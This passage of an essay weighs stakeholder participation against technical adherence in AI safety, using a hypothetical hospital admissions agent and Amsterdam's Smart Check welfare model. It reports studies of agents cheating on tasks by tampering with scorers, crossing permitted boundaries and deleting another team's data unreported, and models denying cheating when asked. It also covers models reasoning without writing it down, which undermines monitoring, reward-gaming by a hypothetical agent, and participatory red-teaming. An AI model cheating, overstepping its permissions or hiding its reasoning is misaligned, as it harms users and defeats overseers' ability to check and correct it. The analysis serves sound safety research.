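If the agent follows the managers' rule perfectly, the harm is easier to predict, because it falls on patients with several chronic illnesses. Under the old system, a nurse could move some of them up the list, and busy staff sometimes forgot or ignored the rule, but the agent applies it every time. It may also find ways to free up beds that the managers had not considered or forbidden, such as suggesting to long-stay patients that they try another hospital. Bed turnover improves, and no alarm sounds because nothing has malfunctioned. If the rule gives no weight to staff objections, the agent has no reason to slow down when a nurse protests. The better the agent works, the more reliably it harms these patients, and if the vendor sells it to fifty hospitals, it will do so in all of them.

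If the agent follows the managers' rule poorly, a fault might occasionally give a chronically ill patient a bed that the rule would have denied, but nobody can rely on that. When a patient dies while waiting, investigators may find and repair the fault. The hospital would then have an agent that follows the managers' rule perfectly, and might consider the problem solved.

These cases support the second premise, because patients can still come to harm when an excellent rule is poorly followed. They also show that the argument applies in reverse, since adherence alone can't make a capable system safe either.

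### Whether participants settle more than the target

The first premise is too narrow for the most ambitious kinds of participation. People who own a project can decide not to build the system, limit it to drafting letters, or require a nurse to approve every admission. Each of these decisions protects patients without requiring a more reliable agent.

Value-sensitive design can also cover more than the choice of values. Umbrello and van de Poel's version includes small trials and monitoring after launch to check whether a system stops adhering to those values as it learns. The method leaves engineers to correct any problems found through monitoring.

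The premise describes most projects, because participants rarely decide whether the system is built. A more accurate first premise would be that stakeholder-centred design settles the target, and sometimes also whether people use the system and under what supervision. The conclusion then applies to any capable system that people decide to run, including an agent the patients vote for, because they still need it to work.

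### Whose harm counts

The second premise is that safety is something everyone recognises. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, challenge this in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They point out that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They consider the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and call for a sociotechnical approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying the risks of an AI system as part of the wider social systems around it.

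Suppose the hospital's safety report counts only deaths and injuries on the wards. It would leave out a patient who dies at home after eight weeks on the waiting list. Under the managers' rule, the agent could achieve an excellent safety record by admitting people who were unlikely to die. To decide that deaths at home should count, the hospital has to decide whose interests matter, which is the same question it faced when it chose the target.

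Policymakers have also defined safety in different ways. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes how the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke of threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, was wary even of this broad definition because it still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, proposes that the field should cover all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI and judge each on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between them. Bias and privacy would then belong to AI safety as much as the control of advanced systems does.

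This objection is right about the agent that follows the managers' rule. That agent is unsafe for people with chronic illnesses, even though it would pass any test of whether it does what its operator wants. But adherence is still needed. An agent that records sick people as having declined a bed will cause harm, however widely the hospital defines it. The premise is that safety *also* requires adherence, and Lazar and Nelson give no reason to doubt that.

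Under the broadest definition, every complaint about a target is a safety problem. "Safe" then means little more than "good", and a hospital may find it harder to tell which problems should make it switch the agent off immediately. Gabriel keeps the two ideas separate. He treats safety requirements as one rough limit on acceptable AI and adds a second, that AI should not act against people's interests. A hospital could use both limits, as long as it doesn't present an agent that meets only the first as safe for everybody.

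### Whether a better target is easier to follow

The third premise separates choosing a target from getting a system to follow it. Gabriel himself doubts that the two are so separate, because he thinks the methods developers use to build AI may influence which values they can build in. He questions a "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. People who accept this thesis sometimes conclude that the philosophical questions can wait.

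He focuses mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. This resembles utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. It is less clear how to use reinforcement learning to teach respect for rights, because a right is supposed to rule out certain actions even when they would produce a better total.

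Suppose the hospital's developers give the agent a reward of −1 for every day that a patient spends waiting. The patients' rule also forbids making anyone leave hospital against their will, so the developers add a penalty of −50 for each forced discharge. If forcing one patient out would save the others 60 days of waiting, the agent would make a net gain of 10 by breaking the rule. A penalty of −1,000 would prevent this, but not a forced discharge that saved 1,100 days. An infinite penalty would stop the agent from taking any action with even a tiny chance of forcing someone out, so it might never arrange a discharge. Gabriel mentions methods that treat such limits as constraints rather than penalties, but developers have to specify the constraints fully in advance, and the system tends to respect them only approximately.

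*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes up Gabriel's doubt and adds that targets differ in how much the relevant data costs and how far developers can trust it. The hospital already records how long patients stay, but to train an agent to treat them with dignity, it would have to ask them how they were treated. Patients who had learned to expect little might say they were treated well.

A better target can also prevent some failures. The managers' rule gives an agent a single number to improve, so the agent can sacrifice anything the number leaves out. If patients have said that people who live alone need extra help, a developer is less likely to score the agent on how quickly it clears the list, and may notice that unanswered messages should not be counted as refusals.

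So the choice of target affects how well a system adheres to it, but not always in the patients' favour. A short expected stay is easy to measure and reward. Dignity and a right not to be forced out are much harder to measure or reward, and patients are more likely than managers to ask for them. An inclusive target may therefore be harder to adhere to than a narrow one. This complicates the third premise but doesn't refute it, because the premise is only that choosing well is not enough.

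Some of Gabriel's technical worries are now dated. In 2020 he wrote that most AI systems were far from being able to understand what a reason is, as some moral theories require. Language models now discuss reasons fluently, and developers can train them on principles written in ordinary English. The important question is how far a model acts on the principles it can explain.

### Teaching a model its constitution

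The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic. The company had found that AI models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas where they could reach a goal by doing something clearly wrong. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training older Claude models not to do this, using Anthropic's constitution for Claude as the standard of good behaviour.

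The table shows how often the model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, in three kinds of dilemma after different types of extra training.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour, % |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in similar dilemmas | 15 |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | 3 |
| A larger set of those examples | 1 |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 1 |
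| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19 |

Showing the model good behaviour in situations close to the test helped surprisingly little. The model did much better when the examples explained the reasons for the behaviour. The advice examples are the most interesting case because they were least like the test. In them, a person had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the test the AI had to act. They achieved the same rate as the large set of examples with about a twenty-eighth as much data.

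Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one kind of dilemma, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to behave better, which suggests they had not simply memorised it. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning.

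These results support the third premise, but they count against an extreme version of it, that writing down good values makes no difference to what a model does. Anthropic's view of good behaviour was the same in every row of the table, while the rate of misbehaviour varied from 1 to 22 per cent with the method of training. A hospital that chose an excellent rule could end up with a model anywhere in that range, depending on training that its patients never see.

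The study also shows how a developer can misjudge adherence from a test score. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a misbehaviour rate of nearly zero on one kind of dilemma, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The hospital could make the same mistake if it tested its agent on the sample cases the patients discussed.

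Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and they say that a perfect score on their tests doesn't guarantee safety. Unlike Collective Constitutional AI, their study did not compare Anthropic's constitution with one from the public.

The importance of reasons may strengthen the case for participation. A vote shows a developer which rule patients prefer, and a record of their deliberation also shows why. If models learn more from explanations than from bare examples, the minutes of the patients' meetings might be more useful for training than the result of their ballot. None of these studies tested this.

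### How far the training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier study, which had found the same problem with some of its methods, but it suggests that the successes of May 2026 had not solved the problem for newer models.

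Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside a model, also worries about how to check adherence. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so this check may become less reliable. A hospital that audited its agent by reading the agent's explanations would have the same difficulty.

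Other work shows that developers can improve adherence somewhat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each failure, carried over to tests that the agents had not trained for, and worked on larger models. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers already had good tests for these failures. Anthropic cautions that the tests are only proxies for real misbehaviour, and that the study did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

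### Breaking rules that nobody disputes

It is often hard to tell whether a model misbehaved because it had the wrong target or because it failed to follow the right one. Cheating is easier to judge, because hardly anyone thinks an AI agent should fake its results. When an agent does so, a disagreement about values is unlikely to be the cause.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted something another team was still using and did not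 report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, and its earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. All the models had the same tasks, so the differences come from how the companies built and trained them.

The low rates show that good adherence is achievable on this kind of test, but they would still be worrying in a hospital. If the agent handled 100 admissions a day and went wrong in 0.8 per cent of them, it would mishandle a patient on most days. The real rate could be higher or lower, since Gray Swan's scenarios don't involve admissions. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that such cheating may be a sign of worse behaviour when the stakes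 are higher. That is plausible, but the tracker's cheating rates alone don't establish it.

Telling a model the rule more clearly helps only partly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of security exercises with and without an instruction to solve them honestly. The strictest instruction listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under an instruction than without one. Britain's AI Security Institute had similar results with five leading models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five did not admit what they had done when asked.

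These exercises may exaggerate the problem, because security work rewards finding unexpected ways into a system. Even so, the models in Kouremetis's study had a clear, fair target written in plain English, and some did not follow it. Consulting more people about the target would probably not have changed that.

### What to work on first

Researchers who accept that both target and adherence matter still disagree about which deserves more attention.

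Some put adherence to the chosen values first. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become more capable, they work in settings less like those they were trained in, where it is hard to be sure how they will act. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, looks for ways to shape an advanced AI's motivations so that it behaves well even when it could successfully misbehave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

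Their case is strongest for systems that nobody could easily stop. If such a system doesn't adhere to its target, it makes no difference whose values the target contained. But people have time to improve a poor choice of values if the system adheres to its target and lets them correct it. Someone who puts adherence first can still care about values. Pachocki, for example, also wants to preserve people's agency in a world where AI could do most tasks.

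Others think the first question should be whose values to use. Lazar and Nelson ask in their title on whose terms AI should be safe. On this view, a promise to settle the target later does little for people already harmed by systems that are working as intended. If the hospital spent five years perfecting its agent with the managers' rule before consulting patients, those with chronic illnesses would wait longer throughout that time, and the hospital would by then have arranged its wards and budget around the rule. Community groups may also know things that safety researchers don't. After a workshop at Stanford in November 2023, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society called the absence of such groups from much work on AI safety a notable omission, though it left open what role they should play.

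That workshop brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Many of those who want to combine the two fields think that choosing a system's values and making it follow them are inseparable problems. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, accepts that separating the two problems is convenient for a single paper but says the separation hides how they affect each other. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) argues that technical work without chosen values would provide a way to align systems but no goal to align them with. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the two groups of researchers but finds that they largely want the same outcomes. Gabriel and Ghazavi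 (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, note that most technical discussion is about one person with one AI agent, which leaves out the problem of aligning a system with a whole society.

The two choices are "inseparable" in the sense that each limits the other, but people can still study one without the other. Kouremetis measured adherence to a simple rule without settling any moral question, and the patients could write their rule without knowing how to train a model.

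Whether a hospital should first settle the target or first check that the system follows it depends on the system. With the old ranking software, the hospital should probably have begun with the target, because a nurse could catch many faults but had no reason to question a pattern that managers intended. With an agent that runs admissions alone, the hospital can't rely on any target to protect people until it has good evidence that the agent follows that target. It should not launch the agent before then, whoever chose the target. But it can't safely leave the target until last either. Gabriel suggests that developers may have to design deliberately for AI that can take on a wide range of values, and a hospital that expects its patients to revise the target would need to ask the vendor for this before training begins.

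## What affected people contribute to safety

Before the hospital lets an agent run admissions alone, it needs evidence that the agent will follow the patients' rule. Engineers would gather most of this evidence, but patients could supply some. Mihalcea and colleagues claim that participation helps people anticipate and reduce harm early, but they don't explain how in their short paper. One explanation comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems.

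### System safety engineering

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines it as "the management of hazards" (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). Engineers identify hazards, then eliminate or control them through design and management. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers look at the whole system of machines, people and rules because accidents can happen even when no single part has failed. The hospital had such an accident when the laboratory changed its units. The laboratory reported its results correctly and the admissions software processed the numbers as designed, but very sick patients appeared healthy.

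*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An agent that often misjudges patients may do little harm if a nurse checks every decision. An agent can also harm people without ever making a mistake, if its instructions leave something out. This qualifies the earlier premise that safety requires adherence, because the hospital can also protect patients by keeping the agent's failures from reaching them, though that is much harder when the agent works overnight with nobody watching.

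Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Requirements state what software should do and must never do, and the people it affects often know things about this that programmers don't. Her observation is probably the best general evidence that participation can improve safety. However, it predates language models, and a trained model can also fail in ways unrelated to its written requirements.

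### The steps applied to the hospital

Leveson developed a method of hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which John Thomas explains in the *STPA Handbook*. Analysts begin with losses, which are anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private information. They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind's direction, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.

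Next, the analysts map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They use this map to find actions that could be unsafe. Finally, they work out why a controller might take those actions. The table applies these steps to the hospital's agent.

| Step | In the hospital | What patients might know |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A patient dies or gets much worse while waiting | Many of these deaths would happen at home, where the hospital doesn't count them |
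| Hazard | Someone who needs a bed is not on the list | Some people never join the list because they are afraid of the hospital |
| Constraint | A patient stays on the list until a person confirms that they no longer need a bed | Which questions a very ill person can answer |
| Control and feedback | The agent messages patients and learns from their replies who still wants a bed | Some patients share a phone, and relatives answer for others |
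| Unsafe action | The agent removes a patient who hasn't replied within ten minutes | Strong painkillers make people sleep through messages |
| Cause | Developers rewarded the agent for having few urgent patients on the list | A carer would probably notice the removal first |

The patients don't need to understand machine learning to contribute any of this. Analysts define a hazard without reference to its cause, so a rule that silence never counts as refusal protects patients whether the agent has learned a faulty behaviour or the phone network has failed. Patients can therefore help prevent failures that neither they nor the developers have foreseen.

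However, the method doesn't guarantee that the analysis will include affected people. Thomas writes that a loss can be anything unacceptable to any stakeholder, but also that management, regulations or customers may define the losses. His example stakeholders are users, producers, customers and operators, and a patient at home is none of these. Dobbe wants vulnerable people to take part both when designers create a system and when others supervise its use. Without their participation, a hospital's managers could complete every step alone and protect only the patients already on its wards.

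### Naming harms

Affected people can contribute to safety by naming harms, finding hazards before a system is in use, reporting failures afterwards, and refusing the system.

The evidence for the first is fairly good. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers worked with disabled people to test language models. More than 100 people took part in five online workshops, and a smaller group helped define twelve categories of harm. Some of these would not occur to most developers. If someone with agoraphobia asks a model to list everything that could go wrong outdoors, answering can harm them by feeding their anxiety. A very long, untidy answer can exhaust a reader with dyslexia before they have decided whether to trust it.

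The team then gave 175 requests to three models, one each from Meta, xAI and Microsoft, and judged the 525 answers. About 24 per cent of the answers were harmful. Some requests were designed to provoke a bad answer, but even the ordinary ones led to harmful answers 13.9 per cent of the time. For example, when asked how a blind person can cook an egg, one model gave advice that involved touching the hot pan. Standard safety tests would probably miss this kind of harm because they check mainly for insults, threats and illegal instructions.

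Disabled people did not always agree about what was harmful. Each answer went to two of four evaluators, all with experience of disability, and they disagreed about 27 per cent of the answers. They agreed hardly more often than chance would predict on whether an answer was pitying. The evaluators also rated harms close to their own experience highest. A hospital that asked one patient to speak for all patients would therefore learn mostly about that patient's illness.

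The disabled contributors could in effect veto a category of harm that they did not recognise, but they could not add one unless testers had also observed it in a model's answers. The workshop participants came from a disability network for employees, so people too ill to work were probably missing.

### Finding hazards before use

Affected people can also test a system by trying to make it fail. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many employers regard as inferior. In sessions of two hours or more, the participants drew on their own experiences of discrimination to try to get language models to express this prejudice. Many felt that they were protecting others like them.

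The work was also stressful, and it led some participants to think worse of their own group. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the people the prejudice had hurt most may not have taken part. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how many more problems the participants found than outsiders would have. However, Kim, Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

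Developers also reuse collections of the requests that testers write, so groups missing from one round of testing can be missed in later rounds too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that institutions in richer countries create most of these collections, and that most are in English. If nobody has written requests that reflect migrants' lives, for instance, developers may never examine how a model harms migrants.

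### Reporting failures during use

Once a system is running, the people it affects may notice failures that its operators don't. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes that they report their experiences to an organisation, which would pool the reports to evaluate the system. One patient who says she never declined a bed could be mistaken, but if 30 patients say so, and 25 of them live alone, the hospital has a reason to inspect the agent's records. The paper argues for such schemes but does not test one, so the evidence here is weaker than for naming harms.

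Reporting has worked well enough in aviation and health care to become routine, but Dobbe lists several reasons why people don't use such schemes, including confusing forms, a lack of follow-up and fear that the report will be used against them. A woman who avoids a hospital because of her immigration status, for example, is unlikely to send it a complaint.

Somebody also has to believe the reports that affected people make. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they repeatedly discounted the incidents. Kroll and colleagues also found that before many famous disasters, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, some people knew about the danger but their organisations did not act on it. More information from patients would not have been enough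 in such cases, because the people who knew about the danger also needed the power to make someone respond.

### Refusing a system

Not using a system is the surest way to remove its hazards. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023) counts "heeding their refusal" as one way for affected people to participate, and points out that AI systems can harm people even when they work as intended. Heeding a refusal could therefore prevent harm that would not show up as a malfunction in any test.

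But rejecting a system leaves in place the hazards of whatever it would have replaced. If patients reject the admissions agent, tired staff will continue to assign beds by hand, and some of their mistakes will kill people. Whether a refusal makes anyone safer depends on how the agent's hazards compare with those of the staff, which may be impossible to know without testing the agent. The city of Amsterdam faced this problem when it tried to automate part of its welfare service.

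### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers made this decision at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators could demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of the applications with errors.

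Officials had reason to be careful because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which a national algorithm helped wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later examined Smart Check with the city's co-operation. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), describes a project that followed almost all the usual advice on responsible AI.

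The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postal code. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

Officials also had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much the definition mattered. The first model wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants and 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants. The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and against Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose the first measure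 because it wanted every group to bear an equal share of wrongful investigations.

### The council's objections and the pilot

In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Members distrusted it from the start. In March 2022 they advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they also objected to treating someone's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

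Two months later, the city's own test found that the model was nearly twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality, although nationality was not among the facts it used. The developers corrected this bias by changing how much each past case counted in training, for example by giving less weight to cases in which an investigation of a non-Western applicant had been justified. The corrected model did well on past applications, so in 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 new ones. The table shows which applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

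| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30 per cent | Men, by 14 per cent |
| Corrected model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22 per cent |

In the pilot, the bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications with errors. One likely reason is that more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of real applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the score needed for a flag, but found the new bias harder to explain.

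The city's research platform gives a more favourable account: the pilot appeared to beat the old method, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better documented because they published their data and code. However, they depended on officials to run tests on the applicants' records, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

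In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The elected city council agreed with his decision the following April.

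### Participation, testing or both

Testing had the clearest effect on Amsterdam's decision to stop using the model. Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had asked the city to stop, but the city went ahead. If the pilot had shown that the model was fair and accurate, the city would probably have kept using it, even though the council's objection about fundamental rights would have been just as strong.

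The council warned of discrimination before the city had tested the model, and its advice led the city to remove variables. It may also have made the project harder to defend when the results came in, though the published accounts don't show that Groot Wassink stopped the project because of its advice. Neither the council nor the earlier tests identified the bias against women that appeared in the pilot.

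The city also did not prevent all the harm. The tests on past applications had no consequences for the applicants, but people flagged during the pilot could face a real investigation. A binding refusal in March 2022 would have spared them that risk and saved the city some of the roughly €500,000 it spent.

Such a refusal would also have had a drawback, because the city might then not have measured its caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch applicants, as it did while developing Smart Check. After the project ended, the city went back to relying on the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said that the council had always called the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

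The project manager attributed the council's opposition partly to emotion and fear of another scandal. But such opposition is not unusual among benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions and did not change their basic rejection of it. Better safeguards may therefore not satisfy people who think the city should not score them at all.

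The municipality abolished the council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The official notice does not mention Smart Check. A year later, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) created a successor, whose members the city's executive appoints. The executive must explicitly consider any advice that arrives on time but can still reject it. If Amsterdam proposed another system like Smart Check, benefit recipients could again object to it but not stop it.

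### What affected people cannot see

The people harmed by the bias in the pilot would have found it almost impossible to detect. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women, so that women are wrongly flagged 22 per cent more often. A woman who receives an unjustified visit can't tell from her own case that women receive more such visits. Even pooled reports might not reveal the difference unless the city also knew how many men and women had applied. Many people don't know there is anything to report. At a session for Amsterdam residents described by openresearch.amsterdam, participants generally knew little about the city's use of algorithms.

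Kroll and colleagues describe an American model that selected patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated how sick Black patients were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that using cost as the measure would cause it. A patient could have told them that some people go without treatment they need, but finding out how far this had distorted the scores required comparing many records.

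Volunteer testers can easily miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, and 100 volunteers each try 50 requests, they have only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing one. If the model handles ten million requests a day, it will give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Automated tests can try far more requests than volunteers can, although people still have to decide which answers count as dangerous. Developers could ask patients to describe the harms and use software to search for them.

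Volunteers can't test a model they have no access to. If a company uses a model only for its own research, outsiders never see its output and may not know it exists. The model could still harm them by attacking another organisation's computers or helping to train a flawed successor. Only the company's staff, or inspectors with access to the model, could find the problem before it caused harm.

Reports also come too late if the harm is fast or irreversible. Kim and colleagues make this point in *DisaBench* about answers that hurt people as they read them. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. A welfare office can apologise and repay the money, but if the hospital's agent gives away every free bed overnight, the complaints will arrive after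 patients have died. To prevent this, the hospital has to set constraints in advance, such as requiring a nurse to confirm each removal from the list.

### A public say over the pace of development

Some people who worry about AI expect much larger harms. If a capable system could cause a catastrophe, almost everyone would be at risk, and the all-affected principle would give almost everyone a claim to influence whether and how fast companies build it. Goodin's conclusion that nearly everybody should vote on nearly everything is much more reasonable for a decision that could kill people in every country than for a choice between hospital software and a dialysis clinic, where it seemed absurd.

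Kroll and colleagues would reject the starting point because they think concern about apocalyptic scenarios and hypothetical inventions distracts from how accidents arise in real systems. It can, but agents that cheat and exceed their permissions are already in use, as the previous section described. The public could reasonably ask for a slower pace because of these failures, without first agreeing on whether AI might end humanity. System safety also gives some support to a public role. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who wanted all levels of society to be involved in controlling each type of hazard.

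The argument for giving the public a say is about who has the authority to accept a risk. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon is right to recommend, because she would bear the risk. In the same way, people may have a right to decide whether to accept a risk from AI, even if they decide badly.

The claim that the public would choose safely needs a separate argument. Voters may be more cautious than AI companies, because the companies would collect most of the profits while everybody shared the danger. But voters would also share some of the benefits. Someone with an incurable illness might sensibly want faster progress, despite the risk, in the hope of a treatment. Voters also know less than developers about failures inside a company. The Participation Council's warning about Smart Check proved well founded, but one small group's judgement of one welfare model is weak evidence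 of how whole countries would judge far more capable systems.

Even if everyone has a claim to influence the decision, someone still has to choose how to make it. A majority in one country could accept a risk on behalf of people abroad and of children who can't vote. Giving every person a veto would avoid this, but it would probably block every system, including those that could save lives. National legislatures already have the authority to make companies wait for safety tests, and they could agree on common rules with other countries. If their voters preferred to go faster, the decision might be legitimate, but public approval would not make the systems safer.
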